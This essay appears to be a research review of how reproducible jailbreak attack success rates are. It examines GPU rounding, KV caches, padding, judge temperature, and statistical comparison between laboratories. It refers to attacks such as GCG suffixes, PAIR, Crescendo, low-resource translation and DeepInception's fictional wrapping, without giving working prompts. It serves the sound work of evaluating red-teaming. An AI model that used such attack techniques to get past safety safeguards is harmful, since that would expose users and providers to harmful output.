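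Rounding differences can persist even while two machines are producing the same tokens. To save time, the model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache, and these numbers contain the rounding errors of the machine that computed them. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) examined 59 mathematics problems on which TinyLlama-1.1B, a small language model, gave different responses in BF16 and FP16. For 25 of them, both formats chose the same token when the researchers recomputed only the step where the responses had diverged, so the original disagreement depended on what the cache contained.

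The researchers then swapped the caches. With the FP16 cache, the BF16 model switched to the FP16 model's token on 47.5% of the problems. In the opposite swap, the FP16 model switched to the BF16 model's token about 36% of the time. This experiment compared number formats, not GPUs, but a cache would preserve differences between GPUs in the same way. So feeding a saved response through the model in a single pass does not reliably test whether the model would generate that response again.

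### Batches of unequal length

The finished prompts in a benchmark vary in length, unlike the candidates in a GCG step. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains the usual solution, left padding, which adds dummy tokens to the beginning of the shorter sequences. If one prompt has 90 tokens and another has 120, the first gets 30 dummy tokens.

The padding should have no effect on the response. This requires an attention mask that makes the model ignore the dummy tokens, and position numbers that match the real tokens. If the mask is wrong, the response to the 90-token prompt also depends on the 30 dummy tokens. If the position numbers are inconsistent, the model treats some tokens as closer together or farther apart than they are. These mistakes can change the logits much more than rounding does, and computing in FP32 doesn't correct them.

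Such mistakes can occur without raising an error. *Correctness Forensics for Batch Speculative Decoding* (2025) studies them in batch speculative decoding, where a small model drafts several tokens at a time and a larger one checks them. The larger model accepts different numbers of drafted tokens for different sequences in a batch, so their lengths keep changing. The study compares each output with a reference and finds where they first differ. Wrong position numbers cause an immediate failure, while errors in the KV cache cause a gradual drift.

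*AdversariaLLM* made a similar comparison for ordinary generation. It generated responses to batches of prompts of unequal length, once with `model.generate`, the standard routine in Transformers, and once with its own replacement. It then counted how many tokens matched the greedy-decoded response to the same prompt run alone.

| Model | Matching tokens, standard routine | Matching tokens, *AdversariaLLM* | Ratio |
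|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 23.05 | 40.95 | 1.78 |
| Zephyr-7B R2D2 | 0.45 | 109.95 | 244.33 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 54.50 | 45.55 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 23.70 | 30.15 | 1.27 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 23.30 | 52.15 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.50 | 52.85 | 7.05 |

Rounding cannot explain the result for Zephyr-7B R2D2, a model trained to resist attacks. Its responses matched for 0.45 tokens on average, so at least 55% of them differed at the first token. Llama 3.1's responses usually diverged within the first ten tokens. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, where only rounding differed, one reasoning model's BF16 responses first diverged after 65 tokens on average.

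Phi-3-mini did worse with the replacement, matching about nine fewer tokens on average, but this may be chance. Every average in the table is a multiple of 0.05, which suggests that the test used 20 prompts per model. If so, a single response that diverged 179 tokens earlier would explain the whole decline.

*AdversariaLLM* also reports that 71% of Llama 3.1's 256-token responses fully matched the reference with its own routine, compared with 19% with the standard one. These percentages are hard to reconcile with the table, because if 71% of responses matched for all 256 tokens, the average would be at least 182, not 52.85. Many responses may have ended early, or the percentages may come from a different set of prompts, since 20 prompts can only give multiples of 5%. A smaller inconsistency is that the paper gives the overall improvement as 2.12 times, but its averages across models, 55.60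 and 22.10, have a ratio of 2.5. The improvement for Llama 3.1 is large by either measure, but its exact size is uncertain.

The test shows that a laboratory can change most of its responses just by processing prompts together instead of separately, even with the same GPU, model and suffixes. The test compared tokens, so it doesn't show how many verdicts would change.

Generating one response at a time, or batching only prompts of the same length, avoids padding. According to *Correctness Forensics for Batch Speculative Decoding*, current versions of vLLM and SGLang store the caches of all sequences end to end and record where each one starts, so they don't need to pad again as lengths change. Avoiding padding removes one source of error, but the results can still depend on batch size unless the kernels are batch-invariant.

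### Whether the two statements about GPU randomness conflict

*AdversariaLLM* warns that attacks may give slightly different results on different hardware even with every seed fixed, whereas *JailbreakBench* calls GPU randomness "usually negligible". *AdversariaLLM* attributes the differences to chat templates that change over time and numerical differences between batch sizes, both of which can also occur on a single machine.

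*JailbreakBench* cites only research on training neural networks to support its remark. Its figure of at most 1 to 3 percentage points comes from comparing local runs with runs on the hosting service Together AI for some models, particularly Vicuna and Llama Guard. A difference that small is compatible with attacks that vary slightly.

The two works disagree about what can go wrong in a local run. *JailbreakBench* names GPU computation as the only source of randomness. Padding errors also make the result depend on which prompts share a batch. A list of random sources would miss these errors, because the same batch should give the same wrong response every time. *JailbreakBench* may have avoided them, because its software runs local models through vLLM.

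For hosted models, rounding matters much less than changes the provider makes to the model. In *JailbreakBench*, suffixes that GCG found on Vicuna succeeded on 47% of prompts against GPT-3.5. After the prompts were released, GCG's success rate on GPT models fell to about 5%, which the paper attributes to likely safety patches. If the provider did patch the model, no record of seeds or batch sizes could have restored the earlier result.

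*SoK* (2025), which presents an evaluation framework for attacks and defences, sensibly promises exact replay only for local models run with the same hardware and software versions. It treats each result from a hosted model as a measurement made at a particular time. *JailbreakBench* similarly records the evaluation date and whether a submission used local or hosted models.

### Random sampling with only one token to choose from

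The verdicts in *Comparison requires valid measurement* varied under top-$k$ sampling with $k=1$. Top-$k$ sampling keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens and draws one of them at random. With $k=1$, only one token should remain, so the response should be the same as with greedy decoding.

The judge was a small classifier that always gives the same verdict on the same text, so it did not cause the nondeterminism. To check for errors in their own code, the researchers also used standard Hugging Face calls, and still occasionally got different responses. In the pair they print, one response has "behavior" where the other has "thoughts and behaviors". The wording after that is identical until the length limit, which cuts off the response with the longer phrase three words earlier. A change like this is unlikely to affect a verdict by itself, but if the decisive detail comes near the limit, a few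 extra tokens could push it out of the response.

The paper suggests BF16 and the automatic division of the model among four A6000 GPUs as possible causes, but dividing a model by whole layers should not change the rounding on identical cards. A tie between tokens would be a simpler explanation. If two tokens share the highest logit, which is common in BF16, and the software discards only tokens with lower logits, both remain and the random draw decides between them. The response could then vary even if every logit were bitwise identical between runs. Repeating the test with random sampling switched off would show whether ties were the cause. Without that test, the observation is weak evidence of hardware nondeterminism.

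### Judging the same response more than once

A language model used as a judge has its own rounding errors, batch sizes and decoding settings. *JailbreakBench* compared six judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 prompts and responses. Llama-3-70B agreed with the majority on 90.7% of them and GPT-4 on 90.3%. The benchmark uses Llama-3-70B partly because its weights are public and will not change. GPT-4's outputs are also known to vary even with a fixed seed, and *JailbreakBench* describes it as less deterministic than the models run through Together AI.

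Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's sampling is, can matter far more than rounding. At a temperature of 0, a judge that answers "harmful" or "safe" always gives the more likely label. At a temperature of 1, it gives each label with the probability the model assigns to it. Let $q$ be the probability that the judge labels a response harmful. If a success requires the same label on $k$ independent calls, its probability is $q^k$. With ten calls, the three rules give very different results for the same response:

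| Probability of "harmful" | Temperature 0 | One call at temperature 1 | Ten calls at temperature 1, all "harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | success | 95% | 60% |
| 0.80 | success | 80% | 11% |
| 0.60 | success | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.40 | failure | 40% | 0.01% |

If a benchmark contained equal numbers of these four kinds of response, the average ASR would be 75% at temperature 0, 69% with one call at temperature 1, and 18% with ten calls.

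*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) measured these effects using four attacks (Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo) on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The judges were two versions of Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The researchers ran each attack with five seeds and called the judge up to ten times on the resulting responses.

With the judge at a temperature of 0.5, the attack success rate (ASR) was 12 to 24 points lower when a success required ten "harmful" verdicts instead of one, across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. PAIR's ASR, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. At temperature 0, ten calls always gave the same ASR as one. Raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 lowered ASR by 15 to 54 points. The largest drop was for Crescendo under the ten-call rule, from 86% to 32%. The paper's introduction describes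 this 54-point difference as the amount by which a single call inflates ASR, but in the results section it is the drop in ten-call ASR between temperatures 0 and 1.

As the invented benchmark shows, requiring ten identical verdicts from a random judge can remove most successes even when a single call would change the average only slightly, so that fall does not mean that 54% of the original successes were false. Monteuuis and colleagues regard the stricter rule as a better measure of a reliable attack. Whether it is better depends on what the researcher wants to know, but two papers that use different rules measure different things.

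The sample was also small. The study mentions a set of ten prompts, so with five seeds each rate would come from 50 results. Its confidence interval formula is written for 1,000 prompts and 5,000 results, but the experiments use a subset of *JailbreakBench*, which has only 100 harmful prompts. With 50 results, the 95% interval for a rate of 86% runs from about 74% to 93%. With 5,000, it would be about two points wide. The fall to 32% is too large to be explained by the small sample, but many of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

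None of the four attacks uses gradients. Monteuuis and colleagues say that GCG may behave differently and that their proposed measure doesn't account for hardware nondeterminism. Their results on judging are still relevant, because a judge with a nonzero temperature can give different verdicts on the same response, whichever attack produced it.

A hosted model can return different text for the same prompt even at temperature 0. In a separate test, Monteuuis and colleagues sent each of 20 harmless prompts ten times to two commercial models at this setting. Responses matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A hosted model used as a judge could show similar variation, although a one-word verdict has far fewer places to diverge than a paragraph.

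### Rechecking saved strings

Researchers noticed this problem early in work on hosted models. In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) adapted GCG to models with secret weights by shortlisting candidates without the model's gradient. They attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct through OpenAI's service and counted a success only if the model produced an exact target string under greedy decoding. They used no judge, so any failure on a second attempt had to come from generation.

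When they tried every successful prompt once more, 519 of them (about 90%) produced the target again. They concluded that a prompt would reproduce about 90% of the time on average. But one recheck cannot show how the failures are distributed. Every prompt might work on 90% of attempts, or 90% of the prompts might always work and the rest might never work again. A second recheck would help distinguish these cases, because about 81% of the prompts would pass both checks in the first case and 90% in the second.

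Some prompts are also likely to fail when rechecked because of how the search selects them. If a prompt produces its target on half of all attempts, a search that tests it once and succeeds will record it as a solution, but a recheck will fail half the time. A success rate measured on the attempt that ended the search is therefore likely to be too high, even if the model has not changed.

Hayase and colleagues also measured the noise directly by computing the loss of one prompt and one eight-token target 1,000 times, and found a standard deviation of 0.068. The error of their own calculation was below 0.001, so the variation came from the service, for reasons they could not determine. They did nothing to reduce it because the losses of the best and worst prompts kept by the search usually differed by at least 3. But two of the best prompts could have much closer losses, and noise of this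 size could easily change their order.

OpenAI's content-moderation service, which scores text for harmfulness, also returned varying scores for the same input. Over 1,000 calls, one input's score averaged 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.0004. Variation this small changes a verdict only when the score is very close to the threshold. Researchers can check for this if they save the judge's score along with its verdict.

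With saved responses, a second laboratory can also find out whether generation or judging caused a difference. It can do this without a new search by first running its own judge on the original responses, then generating new responses from the saved prompts and judging those. If the first check changes two of 100 verdicts and the second changes nine, generation probably caused most of the difference. The *JailbreakBench* repository contains prompts, responses and verdicts, which is enough for both checks. *AdversariaLLM* also saves the exact token IDs, so the second laboratory can rule out a changed date or template before it looks for a numerical cause.

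## Comparing attack success rates between laboratories

Suppose laboratory A reports an ASR of 57% for a GCG attack and laboratory B reports 50% for the same attack on the same model. Different GPUs could explain part of the gap, but so could different prompts, seeds or judges. The laboratories need to know how large a gap these other causes would produce before attributing any of the seven points to the GPUs.

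### Sources of variation

Let $p_j$ be the chance that the attack succeeds on prompt $j$ in one run, averaged over everything that can differ between runs. If a laboratory draws $N$ prompts at random from a large pool and chance acts separately on each, the variance of its ASR is

$$\text{Var}(\text{ASR}) = \frac{\text{Var}(p_j)}{N} + \frac{\text{E}[p_j(1-p_j)]}{N} = \frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{N},$$

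where $\bar p$ is the average of $p_j$ over the pool. The first term comes from the choice of prompts, because some are easier to attack than others. The second contains the attack seed, the numerics, the generation of the response and the judging.

For example, suppose the attack succeeds in 90% of runs on half the prompts and in 10% of runs on the other half. The choice of prompts then contributes a variance of 0.16 per prompt, and everything else contributes 0.09. The table uses invented figures to divide the 0.09 among the four remaining sources, because no published study appears to have measured this division for a gradient attack.

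| Source | Variance per prompt | Standard deviation of ASR on 100 prompts, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of prompts | 0.16 | 4.0 |
| Attack seed | 0.05 | 2.2 |
| Numerics | 0.02 | 1.4 |
| Response generation | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| Judging | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| All sources | 0.25 | 5.0 |

The rows combine by adding their variances, not their standard deviations, and which rows apply depends on what the two laboratories have in common. The standard deviation of the difference between their rates is 7.1 points with separate prompts and seeds, 4.2 points with the same prompts but different seeds, and 2.8 points with the same prompts and seed.

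Deterministic kernels would not necessarily make a reported ASR more precise. If they leave each $p_j$ unchanged, the 0.02 moves from the numerics row to the seed row, because the variation that came from rounding now comes from the choice of seed.

The formula also leaves out causes that affect many prompts at once, such as a changed template or a new version of the judge, and testing more prompts does not reduce their effect.

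### The error of one rate and of a difference

The standard error of a single rate is $\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)/N}$. For a rate of 50% on 100 prompts, this is 5 percentage points, so the 95% interval is the rate plus or minus 9.8 points. For the difference between two independent rates of about 50%, each on 100 prompts, the standard error is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, and the interval is plus or minus 13.9 points.

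The first calculation shows how far the ASR might be from the rate on the whole pool of prompts. The second tests whether the laboratories' underlying rates differ when each draws its own prompts. A gap of seven points is well within the 13.9-point margin, so it gives little reason to think the rates differ.

Many studies use fewer than 100 prompts. Beyer and colleagues list papers that evaluated as few as 40 or 50, often without documenting how the prompts were selected. With 40 prompts, a measured success rate near 50% has a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 15.5 percentage points.

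### Comparing verdicts on the same prompts

Now suppose both laboratories used the same 100 prompts and saved every verdict:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 45 | 12 |
| A fails | 5 | 38 |

The 83 prompts with matching verdicts give no evidence that either laboratory succeeds more often. If neither has an advantage, each of the other 17 is equally likely to favour A or B, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5, in either direction, is

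$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{17}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{17} = \frac{2\times 9402}{131072} \approx 0.14.$$

This is the exact form of McNemar's test. The standard error of the paired difference, with $b = 12$ and $c = 5$, is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}} \approx 4.1 \text{ points},$$

which gives an interval from about −1 to 15 points. The formula for independent rates would give −7 to 21, because it allows for a difference between two sets of prompts that were in fact the same.

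The paired test shows whether one laboratory's procedure succeeds more often on these particular prompts. It does not identify the cause of any difference or test whether individual results were reproduced, and 17 were not. In the example with success chances of 90% and 10%, two runs with different seeds have a $2p_j(1-p_j)$, or 18%, chance of disagreeing on a given prompt. Changing the seed on a single machine would therefore produce about as many disagreements as the 17 found between the laboratories.

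A p-value of 0.14 does not show that the laboratories agree, because the confidence interval includes a gap of almost 15 points. To conclude that the two rates are within five points of each other, the whole interval must fit between −5 and 5. Even with an observed gap of zero, an interval that narrow would require about 260 shared prompts if the laboratories' results differed on the same share of prompts as here, or about 770 prompts per laboratory if each drew its own.

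A paired test needs each model's result on each prompt, not just the published totals. Beyer and colleagues re-examined a comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 250 harmless prompts that a cautious model might wrongly refuse. They estimated from a figure that o1 answered 232 and Claude 222, and obtained a p-value of about 0.12 from a test for independent samples. But both models had received the same prompts, so the samples were paired. The paired p-value would be 0.002 if o1 answered everything Claude did plus ten more, and about 0.18 if the two models never refused the same prompt.

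### Larger causes of disagreement

Several ordinary choices can change an ASR by more than a new seed usually does. *AdversariaLLM* reports that correcting tokenisation raised ASR by up to 28% in GCG runs against Llama 2. Beyer and colleagues describe one such tokenisation error. Llama 2 begins every response with a token that stands for a space, but the tokeniser does not add this token to the target automatically. If the target lacks it, the attack also has to overcome the model's tendency to produce that token first. On 100 prompts, GCG reached 91% with the token and 63% without it. This 28-point gap suggests that the "28%" in *AdversariaLLM* also means percentage points.

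Stricter filtering of unreachable sequences mattered far less in Beyer and colleagues' test on Llama 3.1, where the attack success rate was 77% with their filter and 78% with nanoGCG's. Allowing non-ASCII characters gave 73%. The chat template supplied with Hugging Face's Transformers gave 85%, compared with 77% for the one Meta recommends. With 100 prompts, chance could explain part of that eight-point gap, but it is unlikely to explain the 28-point gap.

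Compute budgets also differ. With 500 steps and 512 candidates per step, GCG needs 256,000 forward passes per prompt, while Beyer and colleagues estimate at most about 60,000 for PAIR. They point out that GCG looks inefficient partly because researchers run it for its default number of steps, although it succeeds on many prompts after far fewer.

*AdversariaLLM* measures effort by the number of queries, the elapsed time and the number of arithmetic operations. It records the effort of finding a prompt separately from the effort of sampling responses. Elapsed time is the least suitable limit for comparisons between GPUs, because a faster GPU completes more steps in the same time. Fixing the number of steps or arithmetic operations avoids this problem.

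Changing the judge can have an even larger effect. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GCG with ten seeds per prompt. They scored the responses with a prefix rule, which checks only for refusal phrases, and with GPT-4o, which judges whether the content is harmful. The table shows ASR, with standard deviations in brackets, on harmful requests from AdvBench and on requests for harmful code.

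| Model and prompts | Prefix rule | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AdvBench | 93.3% (2.1) | 62.6% (3.5) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, code | 92.7% (2.4) | 66.1% (4.4) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AdvBench | 68.7% (5.1) | 39.9% (3.2) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, code | 80.6% (3.5) | 63.4% (3.9) |

Changing the judge lowers the attack success rate by 17 to 31 points, compared with standard deviations of two to five points. If switching GPUs acts like changing the seed, its effect should be about as large as those standard deviations. A seven-point gap between laboratories that use different judges is therefore poor evidence of a hardware effect.

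The choice of judge can also determine whether a new method looks like an improvement. Tan and colleagues tested a version of GCG that sometimes accepts a slightly worse candidate. On Llama-3.2-1B, its prefix score was 73.6%, about five points above ordinary GCG, but with GPT-4o as the judge, the two methods' scores were equal within error.

### When two rates measure the same quantity

*Comparison requires valid measurement* treats an ASR as an estimate of a probability, which it calls the estimand. Researchers must define this probability by specifying what counts as success, where the prompts come from, and the conditions of the attack, including the number of attempts. The paper argues that two ASRs support a claim about which attack is better, or which model is safer, if their estimands are meaningful to compare (conceptual coherence) and each ASR accurately measures its own estimand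 (measurement validity).

Its main example is a published comparison of GCG with Generation Exploitation, an attack that leaves the prompt unchanged and varies the decoding settings. The reported rates on Llama 2 13B were 31% for GCG and 89% for Generation Exploitation. GCG had one response per prompt. Generation Exploitation had eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. If a single response succeeds with a chance of only 1%, at least one of 392 independent responses succeeds with a chance of

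$$1-(1-0.01)^{392} \approx 98\%.$$

The gap therefore does not show which method is more effective given the same number of attempts. In the paper's own tests, the success rate of a single response stayed near 20% at most decoding settings, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose as sampling became more random.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a similar example without any attack. When Llama 2 answered 50 harmful requests once each, no answer counted as a success. When it answered each request 100 times, the attack success rate was 100% under a refusal-phrase rule and 50% under a judge based on Qwen3.

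One saved GCG run can also yield several success rates. A laboratory might judge only the last suffix, only the suffix with the lowest loss, or all 250 suffixes, counting the prompt as a success if any of them works. Beyer and colleagues' percentages use the third method, so a laboratory that judges only the last suffix will probably get a rate below their 77%, whatever GPU it uses.

Measurement validity depends partly on the judge's errors. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected ASR is

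$$\text{E}(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

*Comparison requires valid measurement* describes two models, each with a true attack success rate (ASR) of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both, but the expected measured ASRs are 60% and 46%. This happens when the judge's true and false positive rates are 0.90 and 0.30 on one model's responses and 0.76 and 0.16 on the other's. Using the same judge in every laboratory does not solve the problem, because its error rates can differ between models or attacks.

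Comparing two GPUs is easier in this respect because, if the model, attack and judge are the same, the judge's error rates should be nearly the same too. The judge's errors then multiply the true gap by TPR − FPR, which shrinks it, rather than creating one. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, observed rates of 57% and 50% correspond to true rates of 45% and 33%. The correction widens the gap from 7 to 11.7 points but increases its uncertainty by the same factor, so the evidence for a difference is no stronger.

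A full description of a judge includes more than the name of its underlying model. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) tested six evaluation methods, most of them built on the same model, and found that their agreement with human labels differed substantially. *MT-JailBench* (2026), which covers multi-turn attacks, counted an attack as successful only if three judges agreed. The ASR fell most for attacks whose original judges were more permissive, so part of the apparent gap between attacks came from differences between their judges.

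### Whether rankings survive

Beyer and colleagues argue that small datasets, inconsistent implementations, unequal budgets and unreliable judges can make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly. They recommend larger datasets, matched budgets, more than one judge and a manual check of about 100 responses for each new method. They also present the opposing view that machine learning has advanced despite flawed measurements, and that improvements in image classifiers have often carried over to new datasets. On that view, two laboratories might disagree about an attack's success rate and still agree that it beats another attack.

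This is true when a change affects all competitors about equally, and some evidence supports the claim. Nguyen and colleagues scored GCG against three models with three judges. The models came out in the same order every time, although the gaps varied widely:

| Judge | Vicuna-7B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 90% | 74% | 34% |
| Trained classifier | 36% | 24% | 4% |
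| Qwen3-30B with written criteria | 34% | 28% | 18% |

*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a guardrail study, re-scored its stored responses with a stricter judge. The absolute rates fell, but the main comparison, paired by prompt, kept the same direction for every combination of model and attack.

Rankings of different attacks are less stable. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on the same three models. Translation into languages with little training data ranked first under the refusal-phrase rule, with an average ASR of 96.0%, and last under the Qwen3 judge, with 2.7%. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 selected responses only translated the request back into English, so they contained no refusal phrase. The correlation between the two rankings is about −0.46, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse.

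The number of responses allowed per request can also reverse a ranking. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request led DeepInception, which wraps the request in a fictional story, by 32 points. After Nguyen and colleagues limited both attacks to five responses per request, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. That change also reduced the number of separate rewriting searches from five to one, so the number of responses was not the only cause.

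Changing the judge can reverse which of two models appears more vulnerable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* cites an attack that succeeded on 24% of prompts against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

There is no obvious reason why rounding differences would help one attack more than another, so they should mainly reorder attacks that are nearly equal. Suppose each attack's success rate on a shared set of 100 prompts has a standard deviation of three points between runs, as in the example with success chances of 90% and 10%. If the true gap between two attacks is five points, two laboratories will rank them differently about 21% of the time. With a gap of 15 points, this would almost never happen. The claim that rankings stay the same is therefore plausible when laboratories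 differ only in numerical noise, but not when they use different judges or budgets.

### An experiment to isolate the numerical share

To measure the numerical share, a study has to vary the software stack and the seed separately while keeping everything else fixed. One possible design is:

1. Fix 100 prompts as token IDs, along with the model weights, number format, search width, number of steps and chunk size. Draw the random numbers on the CPU so that every stack receives the same ones.
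2. Attack every prompt with five seeds on each of three stacks: an A100 with current libraries, an A100 with older libraries, and an H100 with current libraries. One comparison then changes only the libraries and another only the GPU.
3. Repeat one of the seeds on each stack as a control.
4. Collect the saved suffixes on one machine, generate the responses one at a time with greedy decoding, and score them all with the same judge.

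This adds up to 1,800 attacks. At *MixAT*'s estimate of 36 minutes per prompt, they would take about 1,080 GPU-hours.

The main results are three disagreement rates: the share of verdicts that differ between repeated runs with the same seed and stack ($d_{\text{repeat}}$), between stacks with the same seed ($d_{\text{stack}}$), and between seeds on one stack ($d_{\text{seed}}$). If these were 0%, 6% and 18%, changing the stack would reverse a third as many verdicts as changing the seed. If $d_{\text{repeat}}$ were above zero, at least one stack would not be deterministic. If $d_{\text{stack}}$ were clearly higher than $d_{\text{seed}}$, the researchers should look for a cause other than rounding, such as a different template.

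Disagreements can cancel out, so the study must also check whether one stack has a higher average ASR. With $N$ prompts and $S$ seeds, and little average difference between the stacks, the standard error of the difference is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_{\text{stack}}}{N S}}.$$

With 100 prompts, five seeds and a disagreement rate of 6%, the 95% interval for the difference in success rate between two stacks is plus or minus 2.1 points. Narrowing it to plus or minus one point would take about 23 seeds. Using the same seeds on every stack narrows the interval, which would be plus or minus 3.7 points if the stacks disagreed as often as different seeds do.

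Scoring everything on one machine removes differences in generation and judging from the comparison. A second round of generation can then measure how much generation contributes. The researchers generate responses to both laboratories' suffixes on both laboratories' machines and send all of them to the same judge. In this invented example, the search accounts for six of the seven points and generation for one:

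| | Responses generated by A | Responses generated by B |
|---|---|---|
| Suffixes found by A | 57% | 56% |
| Suffixes found by B | 51% | 50% |

The rates may be harder to separate if suffixes work best on the stack used to find them, because each laboratory's suffixes will then succeed more often on its own machine.

### Exact and statistical replication

In an exact replication, researchers repeat the original computation and look for the first number or token that differs. This requires the same seed and usually the same hardware and software, and the replication fails if even one suffix differs. In a statistical replication, researchers estimate the same success probability again with new seeds and possibly different hardware. The replication succeeds if the interval for the difference between the two success rates lies within a margin chosen beforehand.

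An exact replication can reproduce a mistake. A bit-for-bit repeat of the GCG run that omitted the space token would give a 63% success rate every time, although the corrected attack reaches 91%. Another laboratory could reach 91% with entirely different suffixes, which would replicate the corrected result statistically but not exactly.

Published attack success rates can be fairly close to statistically reproducible. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to turn 30 attack papers into working code and reran each attack under settings matched to its paper. The reproduced rates differed from the published ones by −16 to +20 percentage points. The average difference was only +0.26 points because positive and negative differences cancelled out, but their average size was 5.7 points. For comparison, two independent samples of 100 prompts with a true rate of 50%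 would differ by about 5.6 points on average.

The match with chance is only a rough comparison, because the replications used the papers' own datasets and many rates were probably not near 50%. The procedure also favoured higher rates, because an agent revised the code when a reproduced rate was more than ten points too low, but not when it was too high. The system kept the revised version if it scored at least as well. The study did not vary hardware separately, so it cannot show how much of the 5.7 points came from numerical differences.

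For each step of an attack, *AdversariaLLM* saves the token IDs, loss, responses, judge scores, time and number of arithmetic operations. Its published format has no field for the GPU or the software versions. A record that allows both kinds of replication would include:

- the hardware and software details needed for pinning, from the GPU's full name to the TF32 setting;
- the number format of the weights, logits and loss, and the determinism settings;
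- the seed, search width, number of steps, and the surviving candidates and chunk size actually used at each step;
- the token IDs of the complete prompt, and the suffix and loss at every step;
- the rule for success, including how many suffixes and responses count as attempts;
- every response, with the judge's version, instructions, score and verdict for each prompt.

Most of this takes little space. For 100 attacks of 250 steps each, with 120 tokens per prompt, the token IDs are 3 million integers, or about 12 MB uncompressed.
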